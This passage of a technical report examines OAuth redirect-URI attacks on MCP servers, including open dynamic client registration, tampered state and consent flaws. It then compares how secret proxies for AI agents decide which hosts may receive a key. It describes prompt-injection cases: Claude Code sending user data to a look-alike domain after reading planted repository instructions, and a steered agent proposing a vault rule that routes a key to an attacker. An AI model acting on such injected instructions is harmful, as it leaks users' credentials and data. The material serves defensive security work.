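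The code flow gives the authorization server a second chance to stop a theft, when the code is exchanged for a token, and PKCE strengthens that check. Lodderstedt and colleagues require public clients to use PKCE, recommend it for confidential clients, and require every authorization server to support it. The server must also guard against a downgrade attack, in which the attacker leaves the PKCE challenge out of a forged link. If the server treats PKCE as optional, it issues a code with no challenge attached. When the attacker injects that code into a session at the client, the client sends its verifier as usual, but the server has no challenge to compare it with and may accept the code. To prevent this, the server must refuse any exchange that includes a verifier if the original request had no challenge.

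Audience restriction means that the authorization server links an access token to particular resource servers, and each resource server must refuse a token meant for another. Suppose an attacker tricks a client into using a counterfeit server at `attacker.example`. If the client names that server when it asks for a token, the token will work only there, and the attacker cannot use it to open the victim's photos on the real photo server. But audience restriction does not help if the attacker steals a token meant for the photo server, because the photo server will accept it.

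A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a certain secret key. With mutual TLS, the client proves this when it sets up the encrypted connection. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), it signs a short proof for each request. Someone who steals the token without the key cannot use it, even at the right server. But an attacker who redeems a stolen code can have the new token tied to their own key, so the code still needs PKCE or a client secret. The implicit grant has no standard method for tying a token to a client.

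RFC 9700 recommends both restrictions on access tokens but does not require them, so a provider can meet every requirement and still issue tokens that work for anyone who steals them.

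## Who may register an address, in the case of AI tool servers

In nearly all the attacks so far, the client's developer had registered a legitimate redirect URI, and the attacker needed the authorization server to accept a different one. Many of the servers that AI applications now connect to let anyone register a client over the internet. An attacker can therefore register their own address, which then passes an exact comparison.

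### Why these servers accept unknown clients

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools for tasks such as searching a user's photos or refunding a payment, and an AI application connects to it as a client. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, while remote ones run on the internet and often give access to the user's account at an online service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits.

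The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. The protocol adopted OAuth in March 2025, with the AI application as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the resource server (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*).

OAuth assumed that a client's developer knows which service the client will use and can register with it in advance. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the user picks the server, often by pasting its address into an application that has never contacted it. In an August 2025 post, the MCP maintainers wrote that no application could register in advance with every authorization server it might encounter.

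MCP therefore relied on dynamic client registration, an OAuth extension from 2015 that lets a program register itself. Kenton Varda, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says that practically nobody had implemented it before MCP. Suppose that an invented AI application, Quill Desktop, connects to the photo service for the first time. It sends this request:

```
POST /register
Host: login.photos.example

{"client_name": "Quill Desktop",
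 "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]}
```

The authorization server records the address and returns a client identifier such as `c-2207`, and the login continues as usual. Nobody at the photo service reviews the registration, and the program doesn't have to prove that it is Quill Desktop.

### An exact match with the attacker's own address

An attacker can send the same request with a different address:

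```
{"client_name": "Quill Desktop",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://attacker.example/cb"]}
```

The server returns the identifier `c-2208`, and the attacker sends the victim this link:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=c-2208
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fattacker.example%2Fcb
    &code_challenge=Wm31d
    &code_challenge_method=S256
Host: login.photos.example
```

The requested address matches the registered one exactly. The victim is asked on the consent page to let Quill Desktop see the photos, and if they agree, the server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE does not help when the attacker wrote the link, and a client secret would not help either, because the server would have issued it to the attacker. The only remaining defence is the victim's judgement, but the attacker chose the name shown on the consent page.

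Registration can also turn the authorization server into an open redirector. Parad (2025) raised this problem in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a post to the OAuth working group's mailing list, while reviewing the security of MCP servers. Aaron Parecki, a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, replied that RFC 9700 already covers it. The authorization server must first log the user in and decide whether it can trust the redirect URI, and should redirect automatically only if it does. Parad agreed that the text covers the problem but doubted that many providers were thinking about it.

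The workflow program n8n had not taken this precaution. According to Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow*, anyone could register a client with any redirect URI. Clicking "Deny" on the consent page protected the user's account, but n8n still sent the browser to the registered address, which could be an attacker's site.

### A survey of remote MCP servers

Zhou and colleagues measured how common such flaws are. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. About 41% of these offered their tools without a login, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and the remaining 30% (2,428 servers) used OAuth.

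Of the OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic client registration. The researchers could complete a login on 119 of these, after excluding duplicates, servers that failed during the connection, 316 behind strict company access controls, and some others. They connected from the coding assistant Copilot while an extension to Burp Suite, a tool for intercepting web traffic, examined the logins and sent altered requests. The researchers confirmed 325 of the extension's 379 alerts by hand and inspected the consent pages themselves.

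All 119 servers had at least one of the nine kinds of flaw in the study. Four of the nine concern the redirect URI directly:

| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register any redirect URI | 114 | 95.8% |
| The consent step does not show the redirect URI | 72 | 60.5% |
| The server does not compare the redirect URI strictly with the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| The server trusts a redirect URI inside `state` without checking it | 7 | 5.9% |

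(The study gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the nine kinds add up to 335.)

The 95.8% covers only MCP servers that offered open registration and let an outsider log in, because the researchers tested no others. Servers behind company access controls may well be stricter. Hardly any of the tested servers limited which addresses an outsider could use.

Open registration alone does not give an attacker the account, because the victim usually has to approve the login. The study does not report how many servers had both of the flaws in the first two rows, but the flaws affected 114 and 72 of the 119 servers, so at least 67 must have had both. On those servers, an attacker could register any address and the user would not see where the code was going.

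The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers, seven of them for open registration. One of the seven was for a server that gives AI coding tools access to an application's error reports. Another of the nine was for a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records to anyone who connected, without requiring a login. The researchers did not take over real accounts and tested the full attacks only in controlled environments.

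### Servers that still get the comparison wrong

Fifteen of the 28 servers in the table's third row accepted a completely different domain in place of the registered one. The other 13 had weaker faults, such as accepting an unregistered subpath or an IP address written as a decimal number.

One server that let AI tools edit documents in a shared workspace matched redirect addresses loosely and also accepted logins without PKCE. Comparing the requested redirect address with the registered one would have stopped the account takeover that Zhou and colleagues describe. Enforcing PKCE would not have stopped it, because the attacker also wrote the authorization request, although Zhou and colleagues present the missing PKCE as the reason a stolen code was enough to take over an account.

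Cloudflare made a similar mistake in workers-oauth-provider, a library for adding an authorization server to MCP servers. The library stored each client's permitted redirect URIs. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, which carries Cloudflare's own description, the library checked the redirect URI against this list at the code exchange but not when the authorization request arrived. By the time of the exchange, the attacker already has the code and can pass the check by naming a registered address.

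The attack required a victim who had already authorized the client and an application that approved repeat logins automatically. The library lets the application's developer decide whether to approve them automatically, but Cloudflare says many applications do. The library's author said he had thought about the requirement a lot while designing the library, then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. Version 0.0.5 contains the fix, according to Snyk's *Open Redirect Affecting @cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider package* (2025).

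### A redirect URI inside `state`

Many MCP servers stand between the AI application and a service that already has its own OAuth login. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that existing authorization servers rarely support dynamic registration (27 of the 660 endpoints the company tested did), so the MCP server runs a second authorization server for AI applications and logs in to the service as a single client with a fixed identifier. MCP's documentation calls this an MCP proxy server. This section uses "intermediary" to avoid confusion with a secret proxy, which is different.

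One login now runs inside another:

1. The AI application sends the user's browser to the intermediary and names its own redirect URI.
2. The intermediary sends the browser on to the service's login page, using its fixed client identifier and its own callback address.
3. The service sends a code to the intermediary's callback.
4. The intermediary issues a code of its own and sends it to the AI application's redirect URI.

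In the last step the intermediary has to know which address the AI application gave at the start. Of the 81 servers in the survey that worked this way, 40 carried such information through the service's login in the `state` parameter. Decoded, it might look like this:

```
{"client_id": "c-2207",
 "redirect_uri": "http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"}
```

Seven servers accepted this text when it came back without checking whether anyone had changed it. An attacker can start a login, put `https://attacker.example/cb` in the decoded text, encode it again and send the link to a victim. The service checks only the intermediary's callback address, which is correct. The intermediary then reads the altered `state` and sends its code to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues found this in a server for managing databases. They recommend keeping the address on the server and putting only a random reference to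 it in `state`.

If attackers can register clients, though, they may not need to tamper with anything. Obsidian Security demonstrated this at the payment company Square, whose MCP server had a consent page. The attacker registered a client with their own redirect URI, started a login, and clicked "approve" on the consent page themselves. They then copied the resulting link to Square's main login and sent it to a victim who had used the MCP server before. Square's main login recognised the MCP server's fixed identifier, remembered the victim's earlier consent, and showed no page. The `state` in the link was genuine and named the attacker's address. The resulting access let the attacker read the victim's transactions and bank account details.

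To stop this, the intermediary can use a cookie to tie `state` to the browser in which somebody approved the client. Obsidian Security found that an attacker who has taken over a subdomain can get around this defence too, by planting their own cookie in the victim's browser. Giving the cookie a name that begins with `__Host-` prevents this, because browsers don't let one host set such a cookie for another.

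### What the MCP specification requires now

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (28 July 2026 edition) requires exact matching against registered redirect URIs. It also requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse to continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for it. Both rules are sound, but neither stops an attacker who has registered an address.

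#### Consent

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires intermediaries to get the user's consent separately for each client before sending the browser to the service's login. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and its registered redirect URI. The server may store `state` only after the user approves, and must compare it with the user's cookie or session at the callback. The maintainers added guidance on these attacks in November 2025, after Obsidian Security had reported its findings to the vendors.

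Under these rules, an earlier approval no longer covers a client that an attacker registers later, and the attacker cannot approve it on the victim's behalf. The victim can still approve the wrong client, however. The domain `attacker.example` might deter a user, but an attacker would more likely register something like `quill-login.example`, and few users will know which domain the real application uses.

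#### Client metadata documents

The specification has also moved away from dynamic registration. The November edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommended client metadata documents and made dynamic registration optional. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) deprecates dynamic registration but still permits it for servers that support nothing newer.

With a client metadata document, the client identifier is itself a web address, at which the developer publishes the client's details:

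```
https://quill.example/oauth/client.json

{"client_id": "https://quill.example/oauth/client.json",
 "client_name": "Quill Desktop",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://quill.example/callback"]}
```

The authorization server fetches the document during the login. It checks that the `client_id` inside equals the address it fetched, and compares the requested redirect URI with the document's list. Only someone who can publish at that address can change the list, so an attacker cannot add `attacker.example` to Quill's entry. The maintainers also wanted each application to have one identifier, which a metadata document provides, because dynamic registration creates a new database record for almost every installation.

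But the attacker can publish a document at `attacker.example`, call the client "Quill Desktop" there too, and list their own redirect URI. For a similar reason, Parad doubted that metadata documents would prevent the abuse he had described. Parecki replied that the authorization server can now apply a policy based on the domain, and redirect automatically only for known good domains. Zhou and colleagues call the document cryptographically verifiable, which is true only in that HTTPS shows which domain served it. Someone still has to decide whether to trust that domain, and the specification makes such policies optional.

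Applications on the user's own machine are also vulnerable to impersonation, because their metadata documents list loopback addresses such as `http://localhost:3000/callback`. A malicious program on the same machine can start a login with the real Quill's identifier, listen on that port and receive the code. The specification requires the server to display the redirect URI's hostname, but this is `localhost` for both programs. The specification recommends an extra warning and acknowledges that metadata documents cannot prevent this impersonation by themselves. The attack is harder than sending a link because the attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine. The maintainers have proposed that the developer's own server log the user in and sign a short-lived statement vouching for the client.

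*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six changes to authorization in the July edition. Two of them limit where a client sends its own credentials. If a response identifies the authorization server that issued it, the client must check that identity, which helps prevent mix-up attacks. A client must also never reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. These rules are useful for protecting the client, but they don't settle what a stranger may register.

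### Deciding which addresses to accept

The Cloudflare library had a list of permitted addresses but failed to check it. Even a server that checks its list strictly can send codes to attackers if it lets anyone add addresses. Who may register an address is therefore a separate security decision, and the same will be true of a secret proxy if an agent can propose the proxy's rules.

People disagree about how serious open registration is. Tenable's *OAuth Dynamic Client Registration Permissive Redirect URI*, which describes a check in a commercial security scanner, rates it "low". OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) rates a case in the monitoring program Coroot at 7.0 out of 10, which counts as high. The higher rating seems right wherever a stolen code gives access to a user's account and the consent page is missing or uninformative. The Coroot record is from August 2026, a month after the specification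 deprecated dynamic registration, so existing servers may take a long time to change. When Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers, only three supported client metadata documents.

A server that keeps dynamic registration can restrict the addresses it accepts. Obsidian Security saw MCP servers that allowed only `localhost`, address schemes belonging to known applications, such as `cursor://`, and pre-approved domains. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar list. This prevents `attacker.example` from being registered, although a malicious program on the user's machine can still use `localhost`. The developer of a new web-based AI application also has to ask each service for approval, which dynamic registration was meant to avoid.

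Square chose this remedy after learning of the attack on its MCP server, but applied the restriction only to new registrations. Clients that had registered earlier kept their addresses, and the attack still worked through them. Stricter matching would not have stopped the attack, which used the exact address on record. Square also had to remove or recheck the addresses it had already accepted.

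## How secret proxies for AI agents decide where a key may go

A secret proxy uses a rule to decide which hosts may receive a key, so it matters how the rule is worded and who writes it. Current products differ on both. One accepts only exact host names, while others accept wildcards or regular expressions. Some release a key to any host if nobody has set a rule.

### One request, from placeholder to real key

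Suppose an agent needs to call the billing service from the first section. The steps below follow *Credential proxy*, from the documentation for the command-line secrets tool fnox, and *Local Agent Proxy*, which describes a similar proxy from the secrets management company Infisical. The host and values are invented.

**Setup.** The user starts the agent through the tool, for instance with `fnox proxy run -- claude`. The tool fetches the real key, starts a proxy on the user's machine, and gives the agent these environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start:

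```
BILLING_KEY=PLACEHOLDER-1
HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:8080
SSL_CERT_FILE=/tmp/proxy-ca.pem
```

The first puts the placeholder where the agent looks for the key. The second configures the agent's software to send web traffic through the proxy. The third configures it to trust a certificate authority the tool has just created. A certificate authority confirms that a certificate belongs to a particular host.

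**Request for a connection.** The agent's software asks the proxy to connect it to the billing service:

```
CONNECT api.billing.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

An ordinary proxy would now pass encrypted data back and forth. It would have the host name, but it could not read or change the header that contains the placeholder.

**Interception.** The secret proxy answers in the billing service's place. It creates a certificate for `api.billing.example`, signs it with its own certificate authority, and completes the encrypted connection with the agent. The agent's software accepts the certificate because of the third setting, and the proxy can read the request:

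```
GET /v1/invoices HTTP/1.1
Host: api.billing.example
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER-1
```

The host name appears twice, in the `CONNECT` line and in the `Host` header, and an agent can make the two differ. Large hosting networks use the `Host` header to choose between customers' sites, so a proxy that checks only the `CONNECT` line could send the key to another customer of the same network.

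fnox compares the request's domain, method, path and header with its rules. If they all match one rule, it replaces the placeholder with the real key.

The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, this one to the billing service, and verifies the service's certificate. Without this check, someone who controlled the network could answer under the permitted name and collect the key. Infisical's proxy also looks up the host's network address itself, so the agent cannot influence the lookup.

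All this protects the key only if the agent has no other way to get it. fnox warns that a program running under the user's account can ignore the proxy settings, read fnox's configuration, or run `fnox get`. To prevent this kind of bypass, Infisical's tool starts the agent in a sandbox that blocks the usual credential files and normally leaves the proxy as the only route to the network. Infisical has since deprecated this proxy in favour of Agent Vault.

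### The theft behind Tokenizer's host list

The hosting company Fly.io built its secret proxy, Tokenizer, for its own web application. In *Tokenized Tokens*, the company explains that it least trusted the part of its system written with Rails, a web framework, and did not want to put more secrets there. But that part still had to call other companies' services, most of which expect a bearer token.

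Fly.io encrypts each token with Tokenizer's public key. The application stores the encrypted text, which only Tokenizer can decrypt. To call a service, the application sends its request through Tokenizer with the encrypted text in an extra header. Tokenizer then decrypts the token and puts it in the `Authorization` header.

On its own, this would not stop an attacker who had taken over the application. The attacker couldn't decrypt the token, but could send the encrypted text through Tokenizer in a request to `attacker.example`, and Tokenizer would decrypt the token and deliver it there. *Tokenizer*, the project's description, adds that the attacker wouldn't need their own server, because a public service that echoes requests back would reveal the token.

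Fly.io prevents this by encrypting the permitted hosts together with the token:

```
{"inject_processor": {"token": "REAL-KEY"},
 "bearer_auth": {"digest": "..."},
 "allowed_hosts": ["api.billing.example"]}
```

The `bearer_auth` entry lets Tokenizer check a password from the application before using the token. The attacker can't edit the list inside the encrypted text. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a new secret with a longer list, but they would need to know the token to include it.

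`allowed_host_pattern` accepts a regular expression instead of a list. The project's example, `.*\.stripe\.com$`, escapes its dots and must match the end of the hostname, two precautions that faulty redirect URI patterns lacked. The list and the pattern are both optional, though. The project's opening example, a key for the payment company Stripe, sets neither, so Tokenizer will send a secret configured that way to any host.

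Tokenizer also avoids the interception step. The application sends it plain HTTP, and Tokenizer switches to HTTPS for the connection to the service. This is simpler than creating certificates, but the network between the application and Tokenizer has to be secure, and Fly.io assumes a VPN secures it.

### What a rule can match

Most of the other products run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated machine or environment, and place the secret proxy where traffic leaves it. The comparison draws on Gondolin's *Secrets Handling*, Daytona's *Secrets*, Docker's *Manage credentials*, and documentation from Deno and E2B. Agent Vault has two rows because the open-source edition, described in Agent Vault's documentation, has different rules from the edition on Infisical's platform. "Not stated" means that the product's documentation on secrets doesn't settle the point, though its source code might.

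| Product | Host | Path and method | Scheme and port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Exact list or regular expression | Not stated | HTTPS to the service; port not stated |
| Gondolin | Exact or `*` wildcard | Not stated | Not stated |
| fnox | Exact only | Both | HTTPS on port 443 only |
| Deno Sandbox | Exact in the examples; wildcards not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Daytona | Exact or `*.` wildcard | Neither | HTTPS only; rules cannot name a port |
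| E2B | One rule per host; wildcards not stated | Not stated | HTTPS only; port not stated |
| Docker Sandboxes, custom secrets | Exact, `*` or `**` wildcard | Not stated | HTTPS only; port not stated |
| Agent Vault, open source | Exact or `*.` wildcard | Path only | Not stated |
| Agent Vault, Infisical platform | One host per service; wildcards not stated | Both | Not stated |

The same wildcard can permit different hosts in different proxies. In Daytona, `*.example.com` covers `example.com` and its subdomains. In Docker Sandboxes and the open-source Agent Vault, `*` stands for exactly one part of the name, so the pattern covers `api.example.com` but not `v2.api.example.com` or `example.com`. Docker uses `**` for names of any depth. Copying a `*.example.com` rule unchanged from Docker to Daytona therefore permits more hosts.

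Deno's examples for secrets contain only plain host names. It documents wildcards and port numbers for a separate setting, `allowNet`, which limits the hosts a sandbox can contact. Gondolin adds every host pattern from a secret to its network allowlist, so a broad pattern also gives the agent more places to send other data.

Path and method rules can limit what an agent does with a key at a permitted host. In fnox's example, the rule for a GitHub token permits only the methods `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH`, and only paths that begin with `/repos/example/`. The agent can use the token to read, create and change things under one account's repositories, but not to delete a repository, because GitHub's interface uses the method `DELETE` for that. With a host-only rule, the agent could do anything the token permits.

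In Agent Vault, the path can also decide which key to send. Its documentation gives the example of two Slack credentials, one for `slack.com/api/*` and another for `slack.com/api/apps.connections.*`. A request to open a connection matches both patterns, and Agent Vault picks the one with more fixed text before the wildcard. An exact host always takes precedence over a wildcard host, even if the wildcard rule has a more specific path.

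#### When the server names the destination

Docker matches the destinations for registry logins much more strictly than the hosts of ordinary keys. Registries, which store packaged software, often leave logins to another server and give a program that server's address when it first contacts them. A malicious registry could name an attacker's server, much like the counterfeit resource servers that Lodderstedt and colleagues describe.

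Docker's proxy accepts a login address on the registry's own host, and knows a few other pairs, such as the one for Docker Hub. For anything else, the user has to register the address:

```
registry:       registry.example.com
login address:  https://gitlab.example.com/jwt/auth
```

The address in the registry's response must use HTTPS and match the registered host and path exactly. Even a trailing slash, as in `/jwt/auth/`, makes the match fail. The proxy can still add the parameters that the login protocol needs. This is nearly the rule that OAuth adopted for redirect URIs, and it suits this case because a remote server chooses the address at runtime.

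### Where in the request the key may appear

A rule that only limits which hosts can receive a key cannot stop an agent from publishing the key at a permitted host. Suppose a proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to GitHub. An agent following an attacker's instructions could write a public comment containing `PLACEHOLDER-1`, and the proxy would replace it with the real token before GitHub published the comment.

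fnox, Daytona and Docker's custom secrets prevent this by substituting only in headers. fnox and Docker also tie a secret to particular headers, so the proxy does not put the key in any other header. Gondolin also substitutes in headers, and in the query if the developer turns that on. Some services do expect a key elsewhere. Telegram, for example, takes it in the path of the address, which fnox, Daytona and Gondolin cannot handle.

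In Agent Vault, whoever writes a rule decides whether the key can be substituted into the path, query or headers of a request. The open-source edition does not support substitution in the body. Infisical's deprecated proxy supported it, and its documentation called the choice of location "the security boundary".

E2B uses no placeholder. The developer writes a rule that adds a header to every matching HTTPS request, and the proxy overwrites any header of the same name that the agent sent. The agent never has to mention the key, so it cannot move it to another part of the request. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes a similar system, in which the developer writes a function for each host that adds the credential outside the sandbox. Functions are more flexible than a fixed rule format, but each developer can make new mistakes in them.

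#### Keys that come back in the response

A permitted service may repeat the request's headers in an error message, exposing the real key to the agent. fnox and Daytona search each response for the key and replace it with the placeholder, but Gondolin leaves response content unchanged.

Docker does this for custom secrets, and also recognises a key that the service has percent-encoded or written in Base64. Docker warns that the search can miss a key that a service splits across separate fields and does not cover WebSocket messages. An agent that can choose how a service formats its output may be able to exploit such gaps.

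A side effect is that users can't test Daytona's proxy with an echo service, because the response shows the placeholder even when substitution worked. Daytona suggests calling GitHub and checking the status code, which is 200 if GitHub received the real token and 401 if it received the placeholder.

The response may also contain a new credential. For example, Google's cloud services exchange a long-lived private key for an access token that lasts about an hour. Tokenizer intercepts the response and encrypts the new token before passing it on, so the application never holds either one unencrypted. For GitHub's equivalent, Tokenizer also restricts the new token to `api.github.com`. Docker normally keeps such tokens out of the sandbox too, but add-on packages called kits can request the OAuth setting `passthrough`, which lets the real token into the sandbox.

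### What happens to other requests

| Product | Request to a host outside the rule | Secret with no host set | Who writes the rule | Follows redirects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Not stated | Any host | Whoever encrypts the secret | Not stated |
| Gondolin | Blocked if it carries the placeholder | Not stated | Developer who creates the virtual machine | Not stated |
| fnox | Refused by default | No rule, so no substitution | User, in a configuration file | Not stated |
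| Deno Sandbox | No real key; blocked if `allowNet` excludes the host | Not stated | Developer who creates the sandbox | Not stated |
| Daytona | Forwarded with the placeholder | Any host | Whoever creates or updates the secret | Not stated |
| E2B | No header added; separate network settings decide the rest | No rule, so no header | Developer who configures the sandbox | Not stated |
| Docker Sandboxes, custom secrets | No real key; network policy decides the rest | Secret needs a host | User | Not stated |
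| Agent Vault, open source | Forwarded without the key by default | Every service needs a host | Person, or agent with a person's approval | Not stated |
| Agent Vault, Infisical platform | Refused under one traffic policy; default not stated | Every service needs a host | Whoever creates the access bundle | Not stated |

Forwarding a request with the placeholder keeps the key safe, but it also delivers everything else in the request. If an agent sends a confidential document to `attacker.example`, Daytona's secret proxy does not stop it, so the user needs a separate network restriction. Gondolin blocks a request that carries the placeholder to the wrong host, which also gives the user an early sign that something is wrong. But this check applies only to requests that contain the placeholder, so the agent can leave it out and still send the document if the network allowlist permits the host.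 Gondolin's documentation warns that the agent can upload any data it can read to an allowed host.

fnox's default is stricter, because it refuses every host without a rule. If the user changes the setting to `permissive`, fnox passes other traffic through without inspecting it. The open-source Agent Vault starts from the permissive side. One passage in its documentation explains that it forwards unmatched requests unless an administrator turns on a strict mode. Other passages describe a refusal for every host without a rule, which presumably applies only in strict mode.

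E2B also forwards a request when the secret is missing, for instance because a developer misspelled its name. The proxy removes the whole header and sends the rest of the request, and the service may then return a 401 or 403 error. No key leaks, but the developer has to work out that E2B's configuration caused the error, not the service.

The riskiest default in the table is releasing a secret to every host when nobody has set a list. Daytona's documentation recommends setting a list for every secret unless there is a specific reason not to. It also says that anyone with permission to create sandboxes can attach one of the organisation's secrets to their own sandbox. If that secret has no list, they can send its value to a server they control, even though Daytona never shows them the value.

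A redirect could defeat a correct host check, as open redirectors did in OAuth. If the billing service redirects to `attacker.example` and the proxy passes the redirect to the agent, the agent's software makes a new request, which the proxy checks as usual. But if the proxy follows the redirect itself with the real key still in the header, the key could leak unless the proxy checks the new host against the rule before sending anything. Users cannot tell from these products' documentation on secrets whether the proxies do this.

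### Who writes the rule

In most products, the person who sets up the sandbox or stores the secret sets the rule for where the secret may go, and the agent cannot change it. Docker also supplies ready-made rules for well-known services. Its `github` service sends the user's token to six hosts that Docker listed. `npm.pkg.github.com`, where GitHub hosts software packages, is not among them, so a user who needs private packages has to add a custom secret for that host.

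Docker's kits can request further credentials and name the domains that should receive them. For kits that don't come with the program, the user has to approve both the credential and the domains, and Docker saves the approval in a file. If a kit later requests more domains, Docker asks the user again. In an automated run, where nobody can answer, the sandbox starts without the credential.

#### Rules that an agent proposes

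The open-source Agent Vault lets the agent propose rules but not edit them directly, and its documentation recommends this workflow. When Agent Vault refuses a request because no rule covers the host, its response includes a hint on how to submit a proposal. A person then receives a link, reviews the proposal in a browser, supplies any missing credential and clicks "Allow".

This is convenient, because the user does not have to predict every service an agent will need. But it puts the agent in the position of a client that registers itself with an MCP server. If an attacker's text has steered the agent, the proposal might contain this:

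```
action: set
name: billing
host: attacker.example
auth:
  type: bearer
  token: BILLING_KEY
```

Agent Vault's rules would allow a proposal in this form, because `set` replaces an existing service of the same name and a proposal may refer to a key already in the vault. The reviewer would not have to enter a credential, a step that might have made them stop and think, and the host would be the only suspicious line.

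The approval therefore protects the key only if the reviewer notices the host and knows which hosts belong to the billing service. The reviewer manages the vault and may know its services, whereas the user on an OAuth consent page usually knows little about the client's addresses. But a reviewer who approves many proposals a day may stop reading them closely.

In Infisical's platform edition, someone instead creates an access bundle, which lists the services needed for a particular job, and each agent session gets one bundle for a limited time. Revoking the session affects a running agent within about a minute. Infisical's description of this edition does not mention proposals by agents. For its deprecated proxy, Infisical lists separate permissions for viewing, creating and editing rules, so an organisation can let an agent's account see a rule without being able to change it.

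### Flaws in n8n's domain restriction

The workflow program n8n has a similar control, and researchers have published several ways around it. n8n users build workflows from components called nodes, many of which send requests to other services. A user can let colleagues use a credential without seeing it, and can limit where it may be sent with a setting called "Allowed HTTP Request Domains". Like an agent behind a secret proxy, a colleague can choose a destination for a secret they cannot read.

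OSV's *n8n's domain allowlist bypass enables credential exfiltration* (2026) describes a flaw in the HTTP Request node's domain check that let an attacker with an n8n account send credentials to unintended domains. According to Corgea's report of the same title, the flaw affected only credentials whose allowed domains included wildcards such as `*.example.com`, so the fault was probably in the wildcard comparison. Version 1.121.0 fixed it, and the recommended workaround for users who could not upgrade was to list each domain explicitly.

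In the four later flaws, n8n did not apply the restriction at all. GitLab's *n8n* (2026) explains the flaw in the language model nodes. These nodes let the user set a base URL, the first part of the address they send requests to, for example to switch providers. A colleague with use-only access could enter an attacker's address there, and n8n sent the credential to it without checking the list. According to SecureLayer7's *n8n*, the corrected nodes check the host of the resolved request against the list and stop with an error if the host is not on it.

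The table also draws on Corgea's *n8n*, GitLab, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65596* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Where the restriction failed | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | HTTP Request node | Faulty check of wildcard domains | 1.121.0 |
| 19 May | `dynamic-node-parameters/options` endpoint | Restriction bypassed | 2.20.0 |
| 9 July | AI Agents feature, when an MCP tool pointed to any URL | Restriction not enforced | 2.27.4 and 2.28.1 |
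| 22 July | GraphQL node | Restriction not enforced | 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1 |
| 22 July | Several AI and language model nodes | Restriction not enforced for a user's base URL | 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 |

Corgea rates the May flaw as critical, at 9.1 out of 10, while OSV gives the wildcard flaw 5.3. Each n8n feature that sent requests had to apply the restriction itself, and n8n kept adding features that didn't. Keycloak's incomplete patch was similar, protecting one response mode but missing another. A secret proxy has an advantage because every request that needs the real key must pass through one program, which can check the destination just before adding the key.

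No known published advisory describes a host-matching flaw in the proxies in the comparison tables. This is weak evidence that their matching is sound, because some of these features are still new. Docker labels its custom secrets experimental, and Infisical has already replaced one proxy with another.

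## What carries over to secret proxies and what does not

Suppose a secret proxy holds an API key that only `api.example.com` should receive. The table shows the results of checking six host names against five rules that someone might write for this key. The exact comparison converts the requested host to lower case first, and the other rules use the text as the agent sent it. `old.example.com` is an abandoned subdomain that an attacker has taken over.

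| Requested host | Starts with `api.example.com` | Ends with `example.com` | `*.example.com` | `^api.example.com$` | Exact, after lower-casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `api.example.com` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `API.EXAMPLE.COM` | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) | Accepts |
| `api.example.com.attacker.net` | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
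| `notexample.com` | Refuses | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `apixexample.com` | Refuses | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses |
| `old.example.com` | Refuses | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses |

The starts-with rule accepts `api.example.com.attacker.net` because it ignores whatever follows the matching text. Anthropic's Claude Code checked its trusted domains this way. A researcher at the security company Praetorian set up a server with a name like `modelcontextprotocol.io.attacker.com`, got a free certificate for it, and put malicious instructions in a code repository. Claude Code then sent data from the user's machine to that server without consent. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24052, soon after the report.

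The ends-with rule accepts `notexample.com` and `apixexample.com` because it does not require a dot before `example.com`. Both are separate domains that anyone can register if they are available. Requiring the dot would exclude them, but the rule would still accept `old.example.com`.

The wildcard also accepts `old.example.com`, a real subdomain of `example.com`. The rule works as written, but the company forgot to delete the subdomain's DNS record. The regular expression accepts `apixexample.com` because its unescaped dot matches the `x`.

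`API.EXAMPLE.COM` leads to the same machine as `api.example.com`, so refusing it only makes a legitimate request fail. Any of the rules could avoid this by lower-casing the host first. Gondolin and Starpod, an open-source proxy written in Rust, both ignore case when they match wildcards. Ignoring case corrects the second row but none of the wrong acceptances. The 2026 OAuth draft forbids this kind of normalisation for redirect URIs, but it is safe for a proxy that has already separated the host from the rest of the request and then connects to that same host.

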